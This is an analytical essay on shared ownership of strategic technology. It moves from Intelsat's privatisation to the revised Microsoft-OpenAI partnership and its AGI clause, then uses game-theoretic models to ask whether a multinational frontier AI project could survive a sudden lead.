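In 1996 Intelsat had 139 member countries, and the American share had fallen to 19%. Full privatisation still looked unlikely. The United States proposed moving newer services into a private company while keeping a smaller Intelsat under government ownership. GAO reported that nearly all members wanted to keep some organisation of governments, mainly to guarantee the services they had founded Intelsat to provide.

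Three years later they decided to privatise it. Competitors had complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax. Its own leaders had come to think that reaching agreement among so many governments took too long, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004).

Congress then used access to the American market to influence the terms. The ORBIT Act of March 2000 made Intelsat's American licences conditional on its becoming an independent company without special privileges. The European Commission warned that the law might conflict with American trade commitments, but Intelsat privatised in line with the Act and nobody brought a trade dispute.

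On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a new company in Bermuda, and the old owners received shares in proportion to their investment. They held 86% of the new company at first, and Comsat was the largest shareholder at 21.8%. In August 2004 its board approved a sale to four private investors that would end the old owners' stake.

The member governments kept a small organisation, ITSO, to protect service to countries that might otherwise lose it. ITSO also tries, with limited success, to protect the orbital positions that the members held in common. Its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) lists two positions that the members have lost in recent years. For one of them, the responsible national authority asked to cancel the registration four days before a new rule to protect such positions took effect.

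### Was it a breach?

The United States probably did not break the agreement in 1984, since it promised to consult Intelsat and made its licences conditional on that consultation. There is a better case that it broke an understanding. The agreement's preamble committed members to the aim of a single global system, and the countries that argued for regional satellites in 1971 had said these should not compete with Intelsat. Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, argued in 1984 that members might have a duty not to defeat the organisation's purpose. Rein and Frank, in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, trace the American commitment back to Kennedy's 1961 offer to provide satellite communications to the whole world.

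Yet the United States had asked for a firm ban on competing satellites, and the other members had refused. It is hard to blame the Americans for later using the freedom their partners had insisted on.

The changes from 1984 to 2001 look more like a renegotiation, though the United States pushed for much of it. Members first gave up Intelsat's protection from competition in private networks and television, then in telephone calls, and finally gave up their joint ownership. American airlines similarly kept their partnerships after 2008 by narrowing them. Intelsat's members had time to renegotiate because a competitor needed years to build satellites, win licences and find customers, and no member could gain much at once by leaving.

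Some of Intelsat's original purpose had also disappeared, because the global network had been built and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Poorer countries still wanted service at the same price as richer ones, but the richer members had less reason to pay for it. Forethought explains that competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in developed countries, and its equal-pricing rule then forced it to cut them in developing countries too. Cables and private satellites had given most large members better alternatives at the same time, so the remaining joint gain was probably too small for side payments to preserve the old monopoly.

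### Why Forethought calls it a success

Forethought considers early Intelsat a success because it broadly achieved what the United States had wanted. Intelsat covered the world within five years and had almost no competition in international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, started only in 1971 and stayed small. Forethought also thinks the allies did better than they would have under a purely American system, because they gained access to the technology and some control over it. But its study concentrates on the early years, when the other members had few alternatives, so Intelsat's early success is weak evidence that shared ownership can hold members together once they have better options.

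The comparison is also weaker for technology with more military importance. Intelsat's members could share their network partly because they kept the most sensitive uses out of it. The 1971 agreement did not apply to separate satellites used only for national security, and armed forces built their own classified systems. The American military still bought ordinary capacity from Intelsat, and in the mid-1980s the Defense Department was Intelsat's largest American user. If the same system had been both the main commercial product and a powerful weapon, members could not have separated the two uses so easily, and a national security exemption might have covered most of what they wanted to share.

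A country that led in such a technology would also have more to gain by keeping it to itself. No member of Intelsat could have won a decisive military advantage by leaving, so its history doesn't show how members would respond to that temptation. Even with satellites, American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. Forethought accepts that military uses would make sharing harder, and suggests giving full access to only a few close allies.

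## Microsoft and OpenAI: a frontier AI partnership rewritten as both sides gained alternatives

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms of their partnership twice in six months, whereas Intelsat's members kept their joint network for 37 years. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2019. OpenAI wanted money for computing power, and Microsoft wanted advanced AI. By 2026 OpenAI could buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft could offer its customers models from OpenAI's competitors or build its own.

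### What each company supplied

In 2019 OpenAI was a research organisation. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation of the deal with Microsoft. OpenAI could have paid for computing by building a product, but it thought this would change its focus. It decided instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

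Microsoft supplied OpenAI with capital and the use of Azure, its cloud computing service, and for several years was OpenAI's only cloud provider. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, states that it committed $13.0 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of this by June 2026. According to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Microsoft became a major AI company by building OpenAI's models into its own products.

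Neither company was as exposed to a hold-up as Essex, whose cable plant could get molten aluminium from only one smelter. A data centre can serve other customers, and a model can run in another company's data centre. But in the early years few companies could have replaced either partner, so each had a poor outside option.

### A right that ends at AGI

Under the original deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI would therefore gain by having AGI recognised early, and Microsoft by having it recognised late or never. Under the charter's definition, they could disagree about which work counts, how reliably a system has to do it, and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

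Suppose the licence is worth $10 billion a year to Microsoft, and OpenAI would gain that amount each year if it lapsed. Getting AGI recognised five years sooner would then be worth $50 billion to OpenAI. OpenAI could justify spending $1 billion on a dispute that raised its chance of winning by only two percentage points, and Microsoft could justify spending as much to prevent that increase. The dispute would also be fiercest when the technology was most valuable.

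The clause could weaken the partnership long before AGI arrived. If Microsoft's discount factor is 0.9 a year, a licence that never lapses is worth nine times its yearly value. A 20% chance each year that AGI ends the licence cuts that to about 2.6 times. Microsoft would then have less to lose by falling out with OpenAI and more reason to develop its own models while it still had access to OpenAI's. OpenAI might be tempted to withhold its best methods until the licence ended.

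The companies later adopted a more concrete test. Willison cites a report by The Information that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until its investment could pay off in full. But deciding whether a system could generate $100 billion still required a forecast. The test also had little to do with the charter's definition, because profits depend on price competition and a product's popularity as well as its capability.

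### The new terms

In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it and OpenAI had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding. A binding agreement followed on 28 October, and the companies amended it on 27 April 2026. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October with those that OpenAI (2026) published in April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
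| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | Continue | End |
| OpenAI's use of other clouds | Allowed for some products, but other companies' software must reach OpenAI's models through Azure | Allowed for all products, which normally launch first on Azure |
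| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, alone or with other partners | No change announced |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | About 27% | About 25% by June |

In October the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRadar pointed out that OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Two months earlier, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration.

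The October agreement probably did more to prevent a dispute by reducing how much depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would now keep its licence to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. It could still lose its exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI, the process for recognising it, Microsoft's exclusive licence and the revenue share had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" requests, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier ones, even if they came through Amazon. The stateless rule was open to dispute because Amazon was going to distribute OpenAI's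 platform for managing teams of AI agents, and agents often need to remember earlier steps. Foley reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

Two months later Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. In return, it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). This works like a side payment from OpenAI to Microsoft, spread over time because its size depends on Microsoft's sales. Microsoft would also keep receiving payments from OpenAI after AGI, though only up to the new cap. It is hard to tell which side gained more without knowing the cap and the percentages.

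Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. They seem to be right about the revenue share, which no longer depends on technical progress, and about the licence, which is now non-exclusive and has a fixed end date. Their conclusion is less clear for research methods, which the April announcement did not mention.

Such a clause can be difficult to remove if the parties disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI would spare OpenAI $20 billion in payments. If OpenAI thinks the chance of this is 50%, it will want $10 billion to give up the clause. If Microsoft thinks the chance is 10%, it will pay only $2 billion. They can agree only if something else is worth at least $8 billion to them combined, such as avoiding a dispute or settling other terms at the same time. The April agreement covered several issues at once, which may have made it easier to reach.

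In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision of the partnership, but it was probably describing the April agreement. The terms it listed are the same as April's, and Microsoft's annual report, published the next day, gives only October 2025 and April 2026 as dates when the companies extended the partnership. At the end of October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described a less exclusive relationship with close financial ties, which also fits the April terms.

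### Better alternatives on both sides

OpenAI gained other sources of computing power first. It agreed in the summer of 2025 to use Google's cloud. In the February 2026 deal it said it would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion. By the end of July Amazon had invested the full amount and held about 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon's investment was almost four times what Microsoft had committed since 2019, so OpenAI no longer depended on Microsoft for capital either.

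Microsoft's most important alternative in April was probably Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Microsoft was already working with Anthropic, which one analyst quoted by Foley thought was arguably the industry leader. Microsoft also invested in Anthropic and told investors in July that it had gained $3.2 billion on the investment in a single quarter (Microsoft 2026).

Microsoft's own models became a stronger alternative later. The company released seven of them in June, too late to explain the April agreement, although both companies may have expected them. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, linked the models to Microsoft's new freedom to compete directly with OpenAI. On the July call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said its products now used a system in which "every model is substitutable". He reported that a Microsoft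 model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. But he also stressed that software developers could still use the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Microsoft's own models had not fully replaced them.

The companies' alternatives and the changes to their contract reinforced each other. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going elsewhere. This made it easier for OpenAI to make a large deal with Amazon. That deal made Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights more burdensome to OpenAI, and the companies dropped them in April. Foley thinks that in the April agreement Microsoft mostly approved what OpenAI was already doing.

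Other pressures also shaped the agreements. OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company in 2025, and Microsoft agreed to support this in the October agreement. Microsoft could therefore ask for something in return, whatever its alternatives. Wes Miller, another analyst quoted by Foley, thought the April terms would help with regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking in customers.

### Why they stayed together

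Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including its revenue share, in the year to June 2026, or about 7% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it booked $10 billion, or about 11% of the total, in the following quarter.

OpenAI accounts for much more of Microsoft's AI business, up to 70% according to Lu Hanzhi (2026), a reporter at the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Microsoft had said that its AI revenue was running at over $37 billion a year and growing by 123%. Lu estimates from these figures that its AI revenue for the whole year was about $34 billion. The 70% share assumes that Microsoft counts all its revenue from OpenAI as AI revenue.

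These figures show how closely the companies are connected, but they overstate what Microsoft would lose if the relationship ended. Microsoft told investors that demand for Azure still exceeded its capacity, so it could resell much of the computing power that OpenAI uses. Suppose $20 billion of the $24.1 billion was for computing. If Microsoft could resell 80% of that capacity at the same price, it would lose only $4 billion of these sales.

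Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a different reason to cooperate. In October 2025 the stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had committed. Because Microsoft owns a quarter of OpenAI, it bears a quarter of any loss it causes there. This deters it from actions that would cost OpenAI more than four times what Microsoft would gain, such as withholding computing power just before an important launch.

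Microsoft's stake also reduced what it would lose by giving up exclusivity. If OpenAI makes an extra $4 billion in profit by selling through Amazon, Microsoft's share of that profit is $1 billion. As a shareholder, Microsoft could also gain from AGI even if its licence ended.

But Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is a poor hostage, because Microsoft would not forfeit its shares by breaking the agreement. The shares also do little to restrain OpenAI, just as General Motors' shares in Fisher Body did little to restrain Fisher Body. Microsoft has hedged by investing in Anthropic, whose shares may gain value when OpenAI loses customers to it.

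OpenAI needed so much computing power that it still depended on Microsoft, and in October 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It could add other suppliers, but it would have struggled to replace Microsoft quickly while computing power was scarce. Ending the relationship also would not have freed OpenAI from the licence or the revenue share.

The partnership therefore survived in a narrower form. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on new terms that reflected their better alternatives, as ice retailers in Sierra Leone did after new factories opened. They dropped the promise of exclusivity, which each new partner had made harder to keep, but continued to trade on a very large scale.

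### What a court could enforce

A court could enforce much of what Microsoft and OpenAI agreed. It could tell whether OpenAI had paid the right share of its revenue, whether Microsoft could still use a model under its licence, and who owned which shares. A company keeps these rights even if it fails to cooperate on something else, so they should not count towards the relationship value.

A court would find it much harder to judge how well the companies work together. OpenAI's engineers can explain a new model promptly and fully, or they can do the minimum. General Groves similarly withheld engineering knowledge from the British without openly breaking the Quebec Agreement. When chips are scarce, Microsoft can prioritize OpenAI's urgent requests or make OpenAI wait. Even some written terms leave room for argument. OpenAI's products launch first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses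 not to support the necessary capabilities", and the companies could disagree about what Microsoft can support.

The $250 billion Azure purchase is a firm commitment, but a court could not make OpenAI pay money it did not have. Foley reports that in late 2025 OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, and that some investors doubted OpenAI's plans to become profitable. If OpenAI ran short of cash, Microsoft might prefer to let it pay later than to bankrupt a company it partly owns. Microsoft says in its annual report that it considers "potential renegotiation of commitments" when estimating future revenue from contracts in general. The value of OpenAI's commitment therefore depends on the relationship as well as on legal enforcement.

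The Amazon deal gave Microsoft a possible reason to sue, but Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated instead, as one would expect if both still had a lot to gain from working together. However, Microsoft may also have doubted that it would win in court.

### What states could learn

Governments that share an AI project could also replace a technical milestone with fixed dates. If a state's obligations ended at AGI, it could break the agreement and still claim to have kept it. No court could make a powerful state respect a fixed date, but the other members could see whether it had, so a breach would do more damage to its reputation.

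An expert panel would be harder to copy. The experts would have to examine systems that a government might consider military secrets, and the government that controlled the systems could decide what the experts saw. States could still follow Microsoft and OpenAI in limiting how much depends on the panel's decision. For example, members of a joint project could keep access to its models for a fixed period whether or not anyone had declared AGI.

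Microsoft and OpenAI's experience is less useful for judging whether states would stay in a partnership. The companies could settle their differences with money, and courts could enforce most of the settlement, but a government might want security or influence that no payment could replace. Microsoft also gained from OpenAI's sales through other clouds, while a state may lose security when its partner shares the technology with someone else.

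The two companies' alternatives also improved fairly gradually and at about the same time. Miller thought that by April neither company was clearly ahead any longer, so neither could dictate terms. Neither had to decide whether to keep sharing a system that would have let it do without its partner permanently.

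## A frontier AI project owned by several states: what a sudden lead would do to it

Microsoft and OpenAI could settle their differences partly because neither expected to be able to do without the other suddenly. States that owned a frontier AI project together might find it harder to settle theirs. One member could pull far ahead within months, the technology could make its partners less necessary, and no court could hold it to its promises. No group of states has built such a project yet, but researchers have published plans for one, and events in 2026 showed how the United States treats its allies when it controls AI that they want.

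### Three plans for sharing ownership

The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts.

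The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train any model without the project's approval.

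Votes follow ownership, except that companies can buy shares but not vote. The United States would own 52% of all shares, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), but the draft treaty leaves out the founders' consent. Until the project sells the last 23% of shares, the United States would own 67.5% of those issued (52/77). If unsold shares don't count, it could then make major decisions alone under the draft treaty as well.

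The plan also divides physical control. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and give each founder a part. Six founders would have to agree to unlock the weights, so six could do it without the United States. The encryption would protect a stored copy better than a model in use, because a computer has to read the weights to run the model.

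*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool chips, staff and data, and could receive licences in proportion to what they contribute. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the United States had about 1,079,000. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but most of these chips would come from American companies.

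Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers ordinary companies to a new treaty organisation. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares in one or more AI companies, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its word. It could also build data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages.

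| | What a member gains | What it could take away | What it would forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: the United States | Control of most decisions; partners' money, talent and chip supplies | The data centres and AI companies on its soil | Foreign data centres and chip supplies |
| Forethought: another founder | About 2% of the profits on average; a say in major decisions | Data centres on its soil; perhaps a copy of the weights | Its shares, future models and AI chips |
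| Abecassis and colleagues: any member | Guaranteed access to models it helped to build | Its own chips and staff, shared methods, perhaps existing models | Future models and its partners' computing power |
| Bostrom: a foreign shareholder | Profits and votes | Data centres on its soil; the money from selling its shares | Shares that the host could freeze |

### Why a state may act before it falls behind

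*Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of its answers is that a state that expects to become stronger can't bind itself to honour today's bargain later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) shows that this problem underlies several explanations for war, and that it arises when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising state to compensate the declining one. The same reasoning applies to other damaging breaks, such as seizing a shared data centre or leaving with its contents.

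Suppose two members share a project that produces total benefits worth 1 a year, and each has a discount factor of 0.9 a year. By acting now, the first member could permanently secure 0.5 a year, which is worth 5 today. If it waits, its partner can offer it at most the full 1 this year. From next year it can count only on the x a year that its weaker position allows, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 9x. The first member therefore waits only if x is at least about 0.444.

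If a state's position will fall to 0.3 next year, waiting is worth at most 3.7 to it, so it breaks with its partner now. The break destroys some of the project's benefits and leaves at least one of the two worse off than a lasting bargain would, but the partner cannot prevent it by credibly promising to compensate the state enough later.

The same fall need not break the peace if it happens in four yearly steps of 0.05. The partner gives the first member 0.95 in the first year, then 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and 0.3 a year after that. These payments are worth 5 in total, as much as acting now. The partner accepts small shares for four years because it will receive 0.7 a year afterwards. A fall in three equal yearly steps would still be too fast to keep the peace.

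In practice a government could hardly hand over 95% of a project's benefits for a year. If it could hand over at most 80%, the first member would act unless its position stayed above 0.467. The fear of a lead can also cause a break before any lead appears, as with the supplier who expected the relationship to end. If there is a one-time risk that the first member's position will drop to 0.3 next year instead of staying at 0.5, the first member acts if it puts that risk above 28%.

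Patience makes cooperation harder here, because a member that cares more about the future has more to fear from being weak later. In the earlier examples, patience helped because it gave a party more to lose by cheating. At a discount factor of 0.8, the first member would accept a fall to 0.375.

Fearon also considered bargaining over sources of power, such as strategically placed territory. A state that gives up such territory to keep the peace is weaker in the next dispute. Model weights have the same property. A member could pay a worried partner money without changing the balance between them much, but giving the partner a full copy of the weights would make it less dependent on the project.

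### Leaving with a copy

Whether a member gains by copying the weights and leaving depends on how long the copy stays useful. Suppose the member gets benefits worth 10 a quarter by staying, and a copy would at first be worth 16 a quarter because the member could use it without restrictions and keep all the proceeds. With a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter, staying is worth 100. If the copy loses a tenth of its value every quarter as the project moves ahead, leaving is worth only about 84. Leaving is worth more than staying if the copy loses less than about 7% of its value a quarter.

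The project's progress is therefore one of its best defences against theft. This defence fails if progress stops, or if the stolen model is good enough to improve itself. A member with few chips would gain less from a copy, though it might still have enough chips to use the model for, say, a cyber attack.

The bridge powers' project would have more to fear from an outside offer than from theft by its members, since a model at or just behind the frontier gives nobody a decisive advantage. If the United States guaranteed one member access to better models, that member's outside option would improve sharply and it might stop contributing to the project. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten equal members would pay $660 million each. If two left, the others would each pay $825 million for the same run, which might persuade a third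 to leave.

### Expelling the partners

Suppose Forethought's project earns 100 a year, of which the United States, as host, receives 52. If it expelled its partners, it could keep all the earnings, so it would gain unless the expulsion reduced them by at least 48%. In the early years, losing chip supplies and foreign data centres might well reduce them that much. The partners become less protected if the project comes to depend less on them.

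In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). By 1 July the government had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

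The foreign users were customers with no shares or votes, so the order broke no promise of joint ownership. But it showed how quickly a host can act through its own law, as Congress did with the McMahon Act. Under the draft treaty, releasing a model requires two-thirds of the votes. The American government could still give an American company working for the project an order that contradicted the treaty, and the company would probably obey because the government could prosecute it.

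In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security problem, and argues that a government wanting to coerce its allies has better methods than shutting down its own most profitable companies. The shutdown was worldwide and cut off Americans too, which supports his view.

Yet Reiners also reports that when the European Union joined an American-led supply chain alliance that summer, it asked for a guarantee of access to American chips and models and did not get one. A few days later Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described Washington as deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyber attacks. The European Union and Canada have since looked for ways to bargain together and reduce their reliance on American AI. Partners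 who fear expulsion invest in alternatives, which then make it easier for them to leave.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

An ally has a different problem if it doesn't know that a lead exists. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption because of discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no affected systems and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

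VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that government and companies had been discussing the work in private since the summer. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Britain learned of the discovery from the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency had heard about it through classified channels, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but declined to identify them. He said that questions about who had made it were "for NSA". The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed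 with the American assessment that the danger was serious but not imminent.

Britain may know much more than it has said, but even though it is one of America's closest intelligence partners, it depended on the United States for the information. It is unclear when Britain found out, or what the United States told the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which would be founders under Forethought's plan.

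The secrecy was justified because details would have helped attackers. Anthropic was more open in July, when it published new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. If companies and governments keep following this pattern, they will tell partners the least about the discoveries that would most change the balance of power.

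This lead should be temporary, because everyone can change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had the new protection, though Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. A government that knew the weaknesses might have an advantage over anyone slow to upgrade for months or a few years. There is no public evidence that the United States used these weaknesses against its allies.

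A jointly owned project would need a rule about who learns of such a discovery first. If the developer is an American company, its engineers will know before the partners do, and the US government may know soon after the engineers. Telling every founder at once would reassure them but increase the risk of a leak, while the others would wonder what else the host was withholding if only it were told. As a compromise, security-cleared staff from several founders could see all test results inside the project but not take the details home.

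### Would the shares still be worth keeping?

Shares in an AI project might seem to become better hostages as the project succeeds, because their owners would have more to lose. A founder with a 2% share has $20 billion to lose if the project is worth $1 trillion, and $200 billion if a breakthrough raises its value to $10 trillion.

But the founder also has to consider whether it will be paid. Suppose it puts the chance of being paid at 90% before the breakthrough and 5% afterwards, because the United States, as host, would no longer need its partners. The founder's share is then worth $18 billion before the breakthrough and $10 billion after it, so it loses value as a hostage even though the project has become ten times as valuable.

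Money may also matter less to a government that fears losing the ability to defend itself. Intelsat's members wanted telephone service and a return on their investment, and their shares gave them both. But a share of AI profits doesn't give a government control over how another state uses the same AI against it.

A lead can also weaken the threat of later punishment. Suppose a host gains 10 a year from cooperating rather than acting alone. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, it loses 90 in present value if cooperation ends forever. If a lead makes it expect to need its partners for only two more years, it loses about 17. Adding a hostage worth 30 raises the loss to about 47, enough to deter the host from breaking the agreement for any smaller gain, but only if the partners could actually take the hostage.

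Under Forethought's draft treaty, the other members could not take the United States' shares without its consent. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could use its 52% to block any penalty against itself. The other founders' shares are easier to take, so the threat of losing shares restrains the weaker members more than the member most able to manage without the others.

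Bostrom hopes that wealthy and influential shareholders in the host country would oppose any seizure of the company, because they would lose money too. This should help against full nationalisation, but less so if the host takes only the foreigners' shares. If a company is worth 100 and foreigners own 40%, cancelling their shares raises the domestic owners' claim from 60 to 100. The domestic owners would lose only if the seizure reduced the company's value by more than 40%.

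Data centres abroad are better hostages than shares. They hold chips that the host would want even if it no longer cared about money, and a foreign government could seize them without asking a court or the project's board. But the host may also be tempted to seize them for their own value, like the deposit that Friedman's rice seller would rather keep. If half the computing power were divided equally among the eight other founders, each would have about 6% of the total. A seizure by one country would then do limited damage, but all eight acting together could halve the project's capacity.

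### Why the project might hold together anyway

The case for expecting breakdown assumes that the lead would be large and lasting, and that one member state could use it without the others. There are reasons to doubt each assumption.

The encryption discoveries suggest that one company's lead over another can be short, even when progress is sudden. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the months before December, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government that progress on the mathematics involved was faster than expected. The exact dates are secret, so it is hard to say whether one company was days or months ahead.

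The project can survive a short lead more easily. Suppose the member in the earlier example, whose position falls from 0.5 to 0.3, can count on 0.5 again once its partner's lead ends. If the partner gives it everything in the first year, it can wait through a lead of three years but not one of four.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies, so their example shows little about how long Germany or Japan would need to catch up after an expulsion. Either country could fall back on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Reiners considers the leading Chinese ones comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the best open models are about three months behind in some abilities, but more than six months behind overall. They expect the gap to grow if governments restrict the release of powerful models. A lead can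 also be missing from comparisons of released models. The encryption discoveries, for example, came from unreleased ones.

A small lead could grow quickly if AI took over AI research. Abecassis and colleagues think followers would probably fall further behind once AI systems could match the best human experts at AI research. To prevent this outside the project, Forethought's draft treaty would require a member with permission to train a large model to let the project check that the model could not do much of the work of AI research. The draft sets no such limit on the project's own models, so a host that seized them might be able to extend its lead alone.

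Even so, dependence on foreign chips should restrain the host. Forethought suggests that the other founders could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to sell them to China. But existing chips would keep working. Suppose the United States expelled its partners and kept earning the full 100 a year until its chips became outdated, and 20 a year after that. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would do better to keep its partners and earn 52 a year unless the old chips lasted five years or more. The threat is therefore a fairly strong deterrent, as long as the lead doesn't let the host replace the missing supplies or gain a decisive advantage before its chips become outdated. The bridge powers, by contrast, depend on American chips themselves.

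Divided control can keep each member's position from falling in the first place. If the partners can still stop the data centres after a breakthrough, the host cannot safely ignore them. However, the control has to last, because if the host could bypass a kill switch next year, the partners would have a reason to use it this year. The number of countries that must agree also matters, because a country that could shut everything down alone could demand money from the rest at any time. Bostrom's version, in which two-thirds of the chosen countries have to act together, reduces this danger but makes the threat slower to carry out.

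Large shared gains help most if they depend on everyone staying. In the example with two members, suppose the project's benefits will double to 2 a year and the weaker member can still count on 30% of them. It will receive 0.6 a year, more than the 0.444 it needs, so it stays. But if a member that acted early could capture half of the larger total, growth would make early action more attractive. Forethought's plan would fund training runs three or ten times larger than others could, so that the project could slow down at dangerous moments. This would leave a member that walked out with few alternatives, but it would also make the project more valuable to anyone who could seize it.

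### Shares that change at milestones

Members could agree in advance to shift ownership or profits when the models reach certain abilities. A partner about to lose influence might receive a larger share at each stage.

In the worked example, the declining member needs its largest payment in the first year, before it has lost anything. If its share grows only after AGI, it has to rely on a promise that the host may by then have no reason to keep. The project should therefore start paying at early milestones, in something the recipient can keep, and must make each payment conditional on the recipient staying that year.

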